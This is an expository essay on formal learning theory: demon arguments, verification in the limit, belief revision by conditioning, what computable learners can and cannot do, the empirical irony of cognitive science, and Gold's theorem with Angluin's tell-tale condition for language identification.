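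No method can decide the hypothesis in the limit. Given any method, a demon can show it 0s until it returns "yes", then a single 1, then more 0s until it returns "yes" again, and so on. If the method at some point stops returning "yes", the demon shows 0s forever, so the hypothesis is true but the method has not settled on "yes". If the method keeps returning "yes", the demon shows infinitely many 1s, so the hypothesis is false but the method has not settled on "no".

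With a small change, the demon can also defeat every method for refuting the hypothesis in the limit. He now shows 0s until the method returns anything other than "no", then shows a single 1, and repeats. If the method settles on "no", only finitely many 1s appear, so the hypothesis is true and the method is wrong. If the method departs from "no" infinitely often, infinitely many 1s appear, so the hypothesis is false and the method should have settled on "no". The hypothesis is therefore Sigma-2 but not Pi-2, and no method can verify its negation, "infinitely many 1s appear", in the limit.

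Genin shares Kelly's view that a method is justified if no other could do better, but concedes that someone might insist that the best possible method isn't good enough. That objection has more force here than in the raven problem. An ornithologist who wrongly conjectures that all ravens are black will eventually see a white one and abandon the conjecture for good. Someone who relies on a method that only verifies in the limit may get a false "yes" again and again, with no final correction.

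### Swans and the effect of background assumptions

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If we write 0 for a white swan and 1 for a black one, the first hypothesis is again that only finitely many 1s appear. Finite evidence still can't refute it. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either colour could be the exception.

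Yet the ornithologist can decide the question in the limit by conjecturing that the colour of the latest swan is the normal one. Every conjecture after the last exception is correct. This is the same rule as before, "yes" after a 0 and "no" after a 1, under a different background assumption. The demon can still force any finite number of mind changes, but not infinitely many, because he would have to show infinitely many swans of each colour, which the assumption excludes. The assumption also makes the negation of "only finitely many swans are black" equivalent to "only finitely many swans are white". Both are Sigma-2, so each is Delta-2.

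The encyclopedia's own rule keeps its current conjecture until more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour, so a stray exception late in the inquiry makes no difference. But this also makes it slower to switch when it should. If the first 1,000 swans are black and all the others white, the latest-swan rule switches at the first white swan, while the 70% rule switches at the 2,334th.

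Other assumptions lower the grade of "only finitely many 1s appear" by different amounts. Suppose the inquirer knows that if the 1s go on forever, the gaps between them never exceed some fixed length, but doesn't know that length. The rule that compares the current run of 0s with earlier runs then decides the hypothesis in the limit. If the inquirer knows that the longest possible gap is 1,000 digits, the hypothesis is verifiable with certainty, because 1,001 consecutive 0s prove that the 1s have stopped. If the inquirer also knows that the 1s stop within the first million places or not at all, the 1,001 digits after that settle the question either way.

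If the background assumption is false, the method may give no warning. Suppose white and black swans alternate forever, so neither hypothesis is true. The latest-swan rule changes its conjecture with every bird, which might make the ornithologist suspicious, but the 70% rule soon settles on one colour and never changes again.

The ornithologist's assumption that one colour eventually prevails is a union of two Sigma-2 hypotheses, so it is Sigma-2 and some method verifies it in the limit. But no method decides it in the limit, because a demon can show white swans until the method returns "yes", then show a black one, and repeat. Testing the assumption first is therefore harder than answering the question under it.

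Patrick Suppes points out in his *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* that many scientists consider investigating background assumptions part of their work, but Kelly's logic of inquiry leaves this out. Kelly takes no side on whether a scientist's assumptions are true, and asks only what a reliable method could achieve if they are. Suppes suggests on Kelly's behalf that another scientist, who doesn't make the assumptions, could investigate them. The swan example only partly supports this division of labour, since the other scientist may face a problem that no method can decide.

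### Which questions have a solution in the limit?

Popper's advice to keep a conjecture until the evidence refutes it fails for the claim "all but finitely many swans are white". An ornithologist who starts with this conjecture can count every black swan as an exception, so she will keep it even if she never sees another white one. The advice works if she applies it to narrower claims such as "at most three swans are black", which a fourth black swan would refute.

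The *characterization theorem* for solvable questions generalizes this idea. If a question has at most countably many answers, some ideal method identifies the true one in the limit if and only if each answer is a union of countably many refutable claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kelly's book for the proof.

Suppose first that some method solves the question, and let H be one of the answers. H is true exactly when there is a stage *n* from which the method conjectures H forever. For each *n*, the claim "the method conjectures H at every stage from *n* onward" is about the data stream, because the data determine the conjectures. The claim is refutable, because a single different conjecture at or after stage *n* would show it to be false. H is the union of these claims over all *n*.

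For the other half, suppose that each answer is a union of countably many refutable pieces. There are countably many pieces in total, so we can list them all. The method works like Putnam's procedure for trial-and-error predicates. It always conjectures the answer that contains the first piece on the list that the data have not yet refuted. The data eventually refute every false piece ahead of the first true one, and from then on the conjecture is correct.

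In the swan problem, the list could begin "no swans are black", "no swans are white", "at most one is black", "at most one is white" and so on. A method that works down this list conjectures whichever colour is in the majority so far, and white in a tie. If we put "at most 1,000 are black" at the top instead, the method conjectures white until it has seen 1,001 black swans. Both methods succeed in the limit, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one list to the other. Carnap's complaint about the short run therefore applies again, and counting mind changes cannot answer it this time, because the demon can force any number of them.

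The same procedure yields a method that verifies any single Sigma-2 hypothesis in the limit. The method works down a list of the hypothesis's refutable pieces. It returns "no" and moves to the next piece whenever the data refute the current one, and returns "yes" otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, the method eventually reaches a true piece and returns "yes" from then on. If the hypothesis is false, the data eventually refute every piece, so the method returns "no" infinitely often. When the pieces are "at most *n* 1s appear", this is the rule of returning "yes" after a 0 and "no" after a 1.

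A question with uncountably many answers, each true on some possible stream, has no solution in this sense. There are only countably many finite data sequences, and a method makes one conjecture on each, so it never conjectures most of the answers. For example, if every stream of 0s and 1s is possible, no method is guaranteed to identify the whole stream.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the refutable pieces with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers add auxiliary assumptions to a broad programme until they can test it. Genin develops the comparison by noting that a hypothesis can be decided in the limit only if both it and its negation are unions of testable pieces. He suggests that this is why scientific debates are usually between two research programmes. The parallel is helpful, but the theorem covers any countable number of answers,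 so it doesn't favour two programmes over three or more.

### Separate pieces and belief revision

The pieces in the swan problem overlap, since "at most three are black" includes "at most two are black". In *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016) prove a version of the theorem with pieces that do not overlap. Each piece is the conjunction of a verifiable claim and a refutable one, which topologists call a *locally closed* set. For example, "exactly two swans are black" means that at least two are black and at most two are. This claim isn't refutable at the outset, but if it is true, it becomes refutable once two black swans have appeared. A question is solvable in the limit if and only if its answers split into countably many non-overlapping locally closed pieces.

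This version also applies when the evidence is not a numbered sequence of digits. Baltag and colleagues start from a countable set of observable properties and assume that the inquirer eventually observes every one that holds. An observation might be that a physical quantity lies between two given values. Suppose that a detector will either register a signal at some time or never do so, and that an inquirer can record only that a signal has arrived. The inquirer solves the problem by conjecturing "never" until a signal arrives. But "a signal arrives" is not a union of refutable claims, because the only refutable claim that entails it is a contradiction. If the inquirer also recorded the time, the hypothesis would divide into refutable claims of the form "the first signal arrives at time *n*". Without the time, we need the more general theorem, which covers "a signal arrives" because every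 verifiable claim is locally closed.

The proof uses *locking sequences* because it can't refer to the stage at which a method settles. Suppose a method settles on answer A whenever A is true. Then every possible world in which A is true has a finite sequence of true data after which no further true data can make the method abandon A. Otherwise, we could feed the method a stream of true data that included every true observation but made it depart from A again and again, so it would never settle on A. Baltag and colleagues show that each finite sequence locks in a locally closed set of worlds. Since there are countably many finite sequences, A is a union of countably many such sets, which can be divided further so that they don't overlap.

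They use the theorem to defend *belief revision theory*, which studies how a rational person should change her beliefs in response to new information. Its standard rules are called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. A person can follow these rules by *conditioning*. Before the inquiry, she ranks all possible worlds by plausibility. As evidence arrives, she discards the worlds it excludes, keeps the rest in the same order, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that remain. Some earlier writers had argued that the AGM rules prevent people from solving certain problems. Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning is universal, meaning that it can solve every solvable problem if the person starts with a suitable ranking.

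For streams of 0s and 1s, we can get such a ranking by ordering the streams according to the first refutable piece on the list that contains them, with earlier pieces more plausible. The most plausible streams that fit the data are then those in the first unrefuted piece, so conditioning leads to the same conjectures as working down the list.

The person must rank more than the answers. If she considers "all but finitely many swans are white" more plausible than the alternative and makes no further distinctions, she will believe it forever, since the data never exclude it. She also needs opinions about how many exceptions there are, which the original question doesn't ask for. Baltag and colleagues call this being "creative". They credit Genin with an example of a problem with only four possible worlds that nobody can solve by ranking the answers alone.

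With more general kinds of evidence, a person may also have to hold inconsistent beliefs. Suppose she is trying to find an unknown whole number, each observation gives an upper bound on it, and the number itself eventually appears as a bound. She can learn it by always conjecturing the smallest bound so far. To do this by conditioning, she must consider 7 more plausible than any smaller number, because the bound "at most 7" leaves all of those open. The same is true of every other number, so larger numbers are always more plausible and there is no most plausible one. Before the first observation, she believes that the unknown number is greater than 10, greater than 1,000, and so on for every number. Any finite selection of these beliefs is consistent, but no number satisfies them all. The inconsistency ends with the first observation. Baltag and colleagues accept occasional inconsistency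 of this kind as unavoidable for a universal learning method.

Their result shows that conditioning itself doesn't prevent an ideal learner from finding the truth. It is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know how to solve a problem, because no single ranking works for every problem and the proof builds the ranking from pieces of a successful method.

### Does the share of 1s tend to one half?

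Some hypotheses are too complex for any method to verify even in the limit. Let *f*(*m*) be the share of 1s among the first *m* digits. (A claim about a coin's chance of landing heads is a different kind of hypothesis, since a fair coin could in principle produce any sequence.) The share of 1s tends to one half if:

For every *k* there is an *n* such that for every *m* ≥ *n*, |*f*(*m*) − ½| < 1/*k*.

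Here *k* sets a tolerance, *n* is a time by which the share has come within that tolerance, and *m* runs over all later times. If we fix both *k* and *n*, the remaining claim is refutable by a single later departure from the tolerance. If we fix only *k*, we get "the share is outside the tolerance only finitely often", which has the same form as "only finitely many 1s appear" and is also Sigma-2. The whole hypothesis is an infinite conjunction of such claims, one for each tolerance, which makes it Pi-3.

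The definition of gradual verification has the same three quantifiers, with levels of confidence in place of tolerances. Reporting a confidence of 1 − |*f*(*m*) − ½| achieves gradual verification here.

A more general construction works for every Pi-3 hypothesis. Such a hypothesis is a conjunction of a list of Sigma-2 claims, each of which has a method that verifies it in the limit. At stage *m*, the construction runs the first *m* of these methods on the data, finds the first one that does not return "yes", and reports a confidence of 1 − 1/*j*, where *j* is that method's number on the list. If all *m* return "yes", *j* is *m* + 1. If the hypothesis is true, the first hundred methods eventually all settle on "yes", after which the confidence stays above 0.99. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of methods, so the confidence tends to 1. If the hundredth claim is false, the hundredth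 method infinitely often returns something other than "yes", and each time the confidence is at most 0.99, so it does not tend to 1.

No method can verify the hypothesis about the share of 1s in the limit, because the demon can defeat any method by proceeding in rounds. In each round he steers the share towards a target, which is 0.6 in the first round, 0.51 in the second, 0.501 in the third, and so on. He does this by showing a 1 whenever the share is below the target and a 0 otherwise. Once the share is closer to the target than the target is to ½, he keeps steering until the method returns anything other than "yes", and then starts the next round. If the method returns "yes" forever in some round, the share tends to that round's target, so the hypothesis is false and the method has wrongly settled on "yes". If every round ends, the share tends to ½, so the hypothesis is true but the method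 never settles on "yes".

No method can refute the hypothesis in the limit either. The demon steers the share towards ½ until the method returns anything other than "no", then shows 1s until the share reaches 0.6, and repeats. If the method settles on "no", the share tends to ½, so the hypothesis is true and the method is wrong. If the method never settles on "no", the share keeps returning to 0.6, so the hypothesis is false and the method should have settled on "no".

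Gradual verification gives little guidance at any particular time. If the share of 1s tends to 0.501, the confidence 1 − |*f*(*m*) − ½| tends to 0.999, even though the hypothesis is false. Someone who sees a confidence of 0.999 can't tell whether it will keep rising. The confidence measures only how close the current share is to one half, not how probable the hypothesis is.

Background assumptions can lower this hypothesis's grade too. Schulte and Juhl consider an inquirer who knows that the share tends either to ¼ or to ¾. Conjecturing whichever value is closer to the share so far decides between them in the limit, although no finite data refute either one. Reichenbach made a weaker assumption, that the share tends to some limit, when he defended estimating probabilities by observed frequencies. Under that assumption, the limit is ½ exactly when for every *k* there is an *m* ≥ *k* such that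 *f*(*m*) is within 1/*k* of ½. This condition has only two quantifiers, so the hypothesis becomes Pi-2 and some method can refute it in the limit. It remains impossible to verify in the limit, because the share tends to a limit on every stream that the demon produces with his sequence of targets. No method is guaranteed to settle on the exact limit either, since there are uncountably many candidates, so Reichenbach's rule gets arbitrarily close to the limit but may never reach it.

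## Is the data stream computable? When the learner is itself a program

The rules for ravens, swans and shares of 1s require only counting, so a program can follow them all and an ideal learner has no advantage over it. The ideal learner gains an advantage when the question is about computation. Suppose digits come out of a sealed box, and the hypothesis is that the stream is *computable*, meaning that some program, given any number *n*, eventually prints the *n*th digit and stops. The binary digits of pi form a computable stream, and the halting stream is uncomputable.

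An ideal learner can verify in the limit that the data stream is computable. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many computable streams. The claim that the data follow a particular stream is refutable, so the hypothesis is a countable union of refutable claims, which makes it Sigma-2 in the Borel hierarchy. The learner works down a list of the computable streams, as it would with the refutable pieces of any other Sigma-2 hypothesis.

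No learner can refute the hypothesis in the limit, because the demon can use the same list. He shows 0s until the method returns anything other than "no", then shows a digit that differs from the first listed stream's digit at that position. He repeats this for the second stream, the third and so on. If the method settles on "no", it is wrong, because the data end in 0s forever and a simple program generates them. If it never settles on "no", it is also wrong, because the data differ from every computable stream.

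### What a program can do

A program cannot reproduce the ideal learner's list. It can list all programs, but some of them never print a digit at some place, and a learner waiting for that digit can't tell whether the program is stuck or slow. The hypothesis, written out in full, has three quantifiers: there is a program *p* such that for every place *n* there is a number of steps *s* such that *p* prints the correct *n*th digit within *s* steps. This makes it Sigma-3 in the arithmetical hierarchy, one level higher than in the Borel hierarchy.

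The extra level is real because no program M can verify the hypothesis in the limit. The demon searches through all finite continuations of the data for one on which M returns something other than "yes", shows M that continuation, and starts a new search. If every search succeeds, M never settles on "yes". But the demon only runs M on finite sequences, which a program can do, so the stream he produces is computable and M should have settled on "yes". If some search fails, M returns "yes" forever on every continuation of the data, including the uncomputable ones.

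This demon cannot defeat the ideal learner. He consults the learner during his search, so if no program can simulate the learner, the stream he produces need not be computable.

A program can't verify the hypothesis gradually either. Suppose M returns degrees of confidence. If the demon could keep finding continuations that push M's confidence below 0.99, he would again produce a computable stream on which M fails. So every finite data sequence has a continuation after which M's confidence stays at 0.99 or above no matter what follows. The same is true of 0.999 and every higher value below 1. The demon strings together such continuations for values approaching 1, inserting a digit of his choice between each one and the next. His choices give uncountably many streams, and M's confidence tends to 1 on all of them. Only countably many streams are computable, so M's confidence tends to 1 on some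 that are not.

A program can gradually refute the hypothesis that the stream is computable, with a confidence that tends to 0 exactly when the stream is uncomputable. For each program on a standard list, the learner records the first place where that program has not yet printed the correct digit. This place keeps moving forward forever if the program generates the stream, and eventually stops if it doesn't. At each stage *m*, the learner checks the first *m* programs and finds the first one whose place has just moved. It reports a confidence of 1/*j*, where *j* is that program's number on the list, or 1/(*m* + 1) if none has moved. If program 7 generates the stream, the confidence returns to at least 1/7 infinitely often, though it may be close to 0 for long periods in between. If no program generates the stream, every place eventually stops, so the confidence tends to 0.

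The third quantifier is needed only because the learner does not know how long to wait for a program to print a digit. If the hypothesis is that some program prints each *n*th digit within 2^*n* steps, the learner can run each candidate for the permitted time and reject it if the correct digit does not appear. This hypothesis is Sigma-2 in both hierarchies, so a program can verify it in the limit.

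### The empirical irony of cognitive science

Many cognitive scientists believe that a computer could in principle do what a mind does. Rapaport argues in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that their thesis should be that cognition is computable, not that human cognition is computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s was about effective computation, and its extension to cognitive science is modern.

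The data stream could record a person's responses in an endless experiment. If everyone's behaviour is computable, so is that of cognitive scientists, and their methods are no more powerful than programs. No such method can verify, even gradually, that the responses are computable. A scientist whose method did verify it would be a counterexample to the thesis that all human behaviour is computable, because no program could reproduce that method. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Kelly calls this the empirical irony of cognitive science.

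This irony is not evidence against the thesis. Scientists can believe it and be right, but if they are, they have no method guaranteed to converge to "yes" exactly when it is true. The argument also assumes that the stream of responses is endless and that there is no time limit on computing each one. Real people give finitely many responses, and a program can store any finite list, so the thesis is only in doubt for an endless stream. People also usually answer within seconds or minutes. The claim that a program could reproduce their responses within a stated time limit is a simpler, Sigma-2 claim, which a computable scientist can verify in the limit.

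### Finding the program

A more ambitious learner tries to find a program that generates the stream. In Gold's version, the learner conjectures the code number of a program and must eventually settle on one that prints every digit correctly.

This is possible if the learner knows that the stream is *primitive recursive*, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The usual programs for multiplying numbers or finding primes are of this kind. A computable learner can list all such programs and, as in Putnam's procedure, always choose the first one that agrees with the data so far. Learning theorists call this *identification by enumeration*. A program can carry it out here because the listed programs always stop, so each comparison with the data takes a finite time.

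The learner cannot extend the method to all computable streams by listing every program that always stops. Belot gives the standard argument in *Mechanical Turkeys*. Given such a list, one could write a program that takes a number *k*, runs the *k*th program on the list with input *k*, and adds one to the result. The new program always stops, but it differs from every program on the list.

This leaves open whether some cleverer learner could manage without a list. Gold proved in the 1960s that none can. Suppose that a program M could identify every computable stream. Given any data, the demon considers two ways of continuing them, with 0s forever or with a single 1 followed by 0s forever. Both streams are computable, and M's current conjecture is wrong about at least one of them, so M must eventually change it on that one. The demon runs M along both continuations until he finds a change,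 shows M the data up to that point, and repeats. A program could carry out his whole procedure, so he produces a computable stream on which M changes its conjecture forever. (Putnam's 1963 argument against universal predictors uses an even simpler demon, who always shows the digit that the learner did not predict.)

A program can learn without enumerating the possible streams. Suppose the observations are whole numbers, and the first is always the code number of a program that generates the whole stream. A learner designed for such streams can conjecture that program and never have to revise its conjecture. Yet no program can list all these self-describing streams, even if the list may include other computable streams. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code number, so for every computable stream there is a program that prints its own number and then that stream. If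 a program could list all the self-describing streams, we could delete the first number from each stream on the list and get a list that included every computable stream, which no program can produce.

Belot traces the discovery of this limit on enumeration to work by Jānis Bārzdiņš, Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum in the 1970s. The Blums also proved that a program can list a set of streams, possibly with others mixed in, exactly when every stream in the set is, in a certain sense, quick to compute. A time limit therefore helps to find the program as well as to verify that one exists.

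### Waiting for a program to stop

Hume distinguished "relations of ideas", which thought alone can settle with certainty, from "matters of fact", which depend on future experience and are never certain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology*, which describes the work of Kelly and his colleagues, calls this division a tragic mistake. It proposes dividing questions first by whether an inquirer can decide, verify or refute them, or can only converge to the answer. "Bread will always nourish" and "this program will never stop" then belong together, because both can be refuted but not verified. However long a program has run, it may still stop. Kelly's own page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Kevin Kelly*, complains that Bayesian accounts of rationality excuse ignorance of whether the sun will rise tomorrow but treat ignorance of whether your computer will halt as a failing.

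The analogy extends to methods. Someone who assumes that a program will run forever, and drops the assumption only if it stops, changes their mind at most once, like the bold ornithologist. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly argues that a version of Ockham's razor is advantageous in both domains. The demon also has a formal counterpart. Given any program meant to predict whether other programs stop, we can write one that contains a copy of the predictor, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. This is essentially how Turing's theorem is proved, and similar arguments apply to many other questions about what programs will do, including AI programs. A reviewer of *Uncomputability* wrote that the comparison would not surprise computability theorists, and Kelly credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold.

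The problem of induction differs from the halting problem in what the inquirer has at the start. A program's text already determines whether it will stop, so an ideal learner can answer immediately, whereas an ideal learner who has seen a thousand nourishing loaves still doesn't know whether the next one will nourish. According to work from Carnegie Mellon University, the problem of induction is like sucking in an infinite noodle, and the halting problem is like sucking on a jawbreaker that fits in your mouth but never dissolves. On this view, the difference matters less than the failure to digest the whole input, which is common to both.

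That judgement seems right for a learner who can only run the program and watch, but a programmer can also read the code. If it says "repeat forever: do nothing", she can prove that it will never stop, whereas thinking about past loaves can't prove anything about the next one. Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. Kelly could reply that any fixed set of sound proof techniques leaves some programs undecided, and that the programmer can only run those and wait. The analogy is therefore much closer for the halting problem as a whole than for most programs people actually run.

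### Testing theories whose predictions nobody can compute

On a simple picture of science, one derives a theory's next prediction, compares it with the next observation, and rejects the theory if the two differ. A program can do this only if the predictions are computable. Kelly and Schulte asked whether a program could test a theory in some other way.

For theories that fix every observation, the answer depends on how many outcomes each observation can have. If the number is finite, no program can verify a theory with uncomputable predictions, even in the limit, just as none can verify the halting-stream hypothesis. To see why, suppose a program M verifies some theory in the limit. On the predicted stream, M returns "yes" from some stage *n* onward. A second program can have *n* built in, even if nobody knows its value. This program generates the tree of all finite data sequences and cuts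 off every branch where M returns anything other than "yes" at stage *n* or later. If an incorrect beginning had surviving continuations of every length, it would also have an infinite one, because the tree has finitely many branches at each point. M would then settle on "yes" on a stream where the theory is false, contradicting the assumption that M verifies the theory. So every incorrect beginning has no surviving continuations beyond some length, and the second program can compute the predictions from the branches that remain.

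*An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* (2006) proves the weaker result that no program can decide in the limit whether a black box is producing the bits of a given uncomputable number. The abstract claims strong implications for the falsifiability of physical theories, but those implications depend on the box producing only bits.

A program can test far more when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the halting stream also recorded running times, so that observation *n* gives the number of steps program *n* takes to stop, or 0 if it runs forever. These predictions are still uncomputable, yet a program can refute the theory with certainty. If the data give 500 steps for some program, the learner runs it and checks that it stops at exactly that step. If the data give 0, the learner keeps running the program and rejects the theory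 if it ever stops.

Kelly and Schulte take this idea to an extreme with a theory that predicts a stream recording, in a suitable code, which statements of arithmetic are true, with a number attached to each entry as evidence. No formula of arithmetic defines this stream, so it lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A learner that is a program can still refute the theory with certainty, because any departure from the predicted stream eventually produces a clash. The learner looks for clashes by checking the entries against one another. If an entry marks "some number has property P" as true, the attached number points to an example, and the learner checks that the stream also marks the example as true. If the entry is marked false, no example may be marked true. The simplest statements are about whether programs stop, and the learner can check those by running the programs.

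Theories that leave some observations open fall in between. For example, the theory that digit *n* is 0 whenever program *n* stops leaves the other digits open. A program can refute this theory with certainty by waiting until some program *n* stops for which digit *n* is 1. It can also list the theory's predictions as programs stop. But no program can decide, for an arbitrary *n*, whether the theory predicts digit *n*.

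### Rejecting a theory as soon as the data contradict it

Suppose that in the halting problem with clock readings, the data give 0 for a program that stops after a billion steps. The data contradict the theory at once, but the learner detects the contradiction only a billion steps later. This delay violates the seemingly obvious rule that a learner should reject a hypothesis as soon as it is inconsistent with the data. Bayesians are committed to this rule, because evidence that contradicts a hypothesis reduces its probability to 0.

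A program that follows the rule can't succeed here. Suppose a program M always rejects the theory when the data contradict it, and doesn't settle on "no" if the theory is true. We could then find out whether program *n* stops by running M on longer and longer finite sequences until it returns something other than "no" on one that includes observation *n*. Such a sequence exists because M returns something other than "no" infinitely often on the predicted stream. M rejects every sequence that contradicts the theory, so the sequence we find must be a beginning of the predicted stream, and its observation *n* shows whether program *n* stops. M would therefore let a program solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

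Kelly and Schulte prove the same for their arithmetical stream. There, even a learner that can consult the answers to the halting problem, or to any harder problem that arithmetic can define, cannot both obey the rule and succeed. An ordinary program succeeds by waiting, since it may need later observations, as well as more computing time, to discover that earlier ones already contradicted the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategy "wait and see more".

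So no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic has a confidence in this theory that tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge that every Bayesian will still get the right answer with probability 1, by the Bayesian's own prior. In his *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Suppes objects that most statisticians consider probability 1 as close to certainty as the real world allows. But the guarantee means little here. If a prior definable in arithmetic gave the theory a positive probability, arithmetic could also define the theory's predictions, which is impossible. So the prior must give the theory probability 0, and the Bayesian is right on every other stream only because she has ruled this one out in advance.

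Suppes also doubts that science offers any interesting examples in which the difference between probability 1 and complete certainty matters. This complaint is harder to answer. Kelly and Schulte describe their hypothesis as carefully tailored, and leave open whether any hypothesis of scientific interest behaves the same way.

One could also defend the rule as a standard for ideal reasoners and require only that a program reject a theory once it has detected the contradiction. The patient program meets that weaker standard. But anyone who defends the rule this way accepts that a norm for ideal reasoners can be bad advice for a computer. *Computability and induction and ideal rationality and the simpsons* quotes a passage from Kelly's website that draws this conclusion. He says "so much the worse for ideal rationality" in cases where a computable agent must choose between it and finding the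 right answer.

The rule also limits what computable learners can do in Gold's problem of finding the program. Belot reports that some sets of streams are identifiable by a program, but not by one whose conjectures always agree with the data. Bayesian learning in that setting is essentially a form of enumeration and has the same limits. Computable Bayesians do better when the aim is only to predict the next digit. They can eventually predict correctly on any set of streams for which some computable learner can. But Belot shows that they can't in general become highly confident in their correct predictions, however much data they see, or use a prior that includes everything they know about which streams are possible.

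## Which language is being spoken? Gold's theorem

A child learning English hears many English sentences but is rarely told that a sentence is ungrammatical. In 1967 Gold published a model of learning from evidence of this kind. In his model, a *language* is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, one of which is the target.

A *text* for the target language is an infinite sequence that contains every string of the language and no others. The strings may come in any order and repeat any number of times. An *informant* presents every string over the alphabet, each labelled as in or out of the target. After each item, the learner guesses a grammar. The learner identifies a language from text if, for every text for that language, its guesses settle on a correct grammar. It identifies a collection of languages if it identifies each language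 in the collection.

Johnson (2004) notes in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that a single language, however complicated, is never hard to identify, because a learner that always guesses that language will be right. Only collections of languages can be hard to identify. One can number the strings over any alphabet, so sets of whole numbers can serve as example languages.

### Finite sets and the set of all numbers

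A learner that always guesses the set of numbers seen so far can identify any non-empty finite set of numbers from text. Once every member has appeared, the guess is correct and never changes.

Now add one more possibility, the set of all numbers. No learner can identify this larger collection. Given any learner, a demon builds a text as follows:

1. He shows 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must do so eventually, because 1, 1, 1 and so on forever is a text for {1}.
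2. He shows 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}. The learner must do so eventually, because the whole sequence could be a text for {1, 2}.
3. He shows 3 until the learner guesses {1, 2, 3}, and continues in the same way with 4, 5 and every later number.

If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the demon repeats the same number forever, and the learner fails on a finite set. Otherwise every number appears, so the sequence is a text for the set of all numbers, but the learner's guesses never settle. A compromise such as guessing the set of all numbers after seeing a thousand different ones fails on every finite set with a thousand or more members.

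The same argument proves Gold's theorem, which applies to any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The demon uses the members of the infinite language in place of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Johnson shows that the result holds even without finite languages, as long as the collection contains an endless chain of languages, each strictly larger than the one before, together with the language that combines them all.

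The theorem applies even to collections of languages that linguists and computer scientists consider very simple. The *regular* languages are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They include every finite language and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify them all from text.

Gold's problem is closely related to whether the exceptions ever stop. If we write 1 whenever the text shows a new number and 0 whenever it repeats an old one, the target language is finite exactly when only finitely many 1s appear. So "the language is finite" is verifiable in the limit but not refutable in the limit, and Gold's demon forces mind changes just as the demon who keeps adding exceptions does.

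### How labels help

With an informant, the learner can guess "all numbers" until some number is labelled "out", and from then on guess the set of numbers labelled "in" so far. If the target is the set of all numbers, the first guess is correct and never changes. If the target is finite, some number is eventually labelled "out", and once all the members have also appeared, the guess is correct and stays correct. The demon can no longer keep both possibilities open, because an informant for {1} must eventually label 2 "out", which excludes the set of all numbers.

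An informant that goes through the numbers in order is an ordinary stream of 0s and 1s. Both "5 is in the language" and "5 is not in the language" are then verifiable. Each language corresponds to a single stream, so "the target is this language" is refutable, and an ideal learner can identify any countable collection by working down a list of its languages. A program can do the same if it can list the languages and decide which strings belong to each. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class than the regular languages, are identifiable from an informant.

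A text gives different open sets from an informant. "5 is in the language" is still verifiable, because 5 will eventually appear if the claim is true, but "5 is not in the language" is only refutable, because 5 could always appear later. A basic open set therefore consists of all the languages in the collection that contain some given finite set of strings. In Gold's collection, "the target is the set of all numbers" is refutable from an informant. From a text, it has the form "for every number there is a time by which it has appeared", which makes it Pi-2, and no method can verify it in the limit.

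The order of a text can make up for the missing labels if the learner knows enough about how the text arises. If the learner knows that a primitive recursive program generates the text, it can search for that program by enumeration, as with any other primitive recursive stream, and guess the language made up of the strings the program prints. Gold proved that every language whose strings a program can list is identifiable in this way. Johnson calls the result an anomaly and sees no interesting psychological interpretation of it.

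### Tell-tales

If a learner guesses a language that is too small, it will eventually see a string that refutes the guess, but it may never see one if the guess is too large. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that *overgeneralization*, or guessing too large a language, is the only obstacle for an ideal learner with a countable collection of languages.

A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, the target cannot be a proper subset of L, so the learner can safely guess L. If the guess is wrong, the target contains a string outside L, which will eventually appear and refute the guess. Angluin's condition is that every language in the collection has a tell-tale.

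The condition is sufficient because a learner can use a list of the languages, L1, L2, L3 and so on, with their tell-tales T1, T2, T3 and so on. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target eventually meets both requirements and continues to meet them. Suppose a different language L*k* comes before the target on the list. If the target contains a string outside L*k*, that string eventually appears and rules out L*k*. Otherwise the target is a proper subset of L*k*, so it cannot contain all of T*k*, and the learner never guesses L*k*. From some point on, the learner always guesses the target.

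The proof that the condition is necessary uses locking sequences, which Lenore and Manuel Blum introduced in 1975. Baltag and colleagues also use them to prove their theorem about solvable questions. Suppose that some learner identifies the collection, and let L be a language in the collection. As before, there must be a finite sequence of strings from L after which no further strings from L can change the learner's guess.

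This sequence must lock in the guess L, since it could begin a text for L. The strings in the sequence also form a tell-tale. If a strictly smaller language L′ in the collection contained them all, the demon could continue the sequence with a text for L′. The learner would see only strings from L, so it would keep guessing L forever, although the target was L′.

Gold's theorem follows. In a collection that contains all finite sets, an infinite language has no tell-tale, because every finite subset of it is itself a smaller language in the collection.

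### Which collections pass the test?

Shafer's lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), which share their title with Gold's paper, give two examples. In the first, each language consists of all numbers except one. None of these languages contains another, so any finite subset of one is a tell-tale for it. The learner can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. If 7 is missing, the guess stays correct once 1 to 6 have all appeared.

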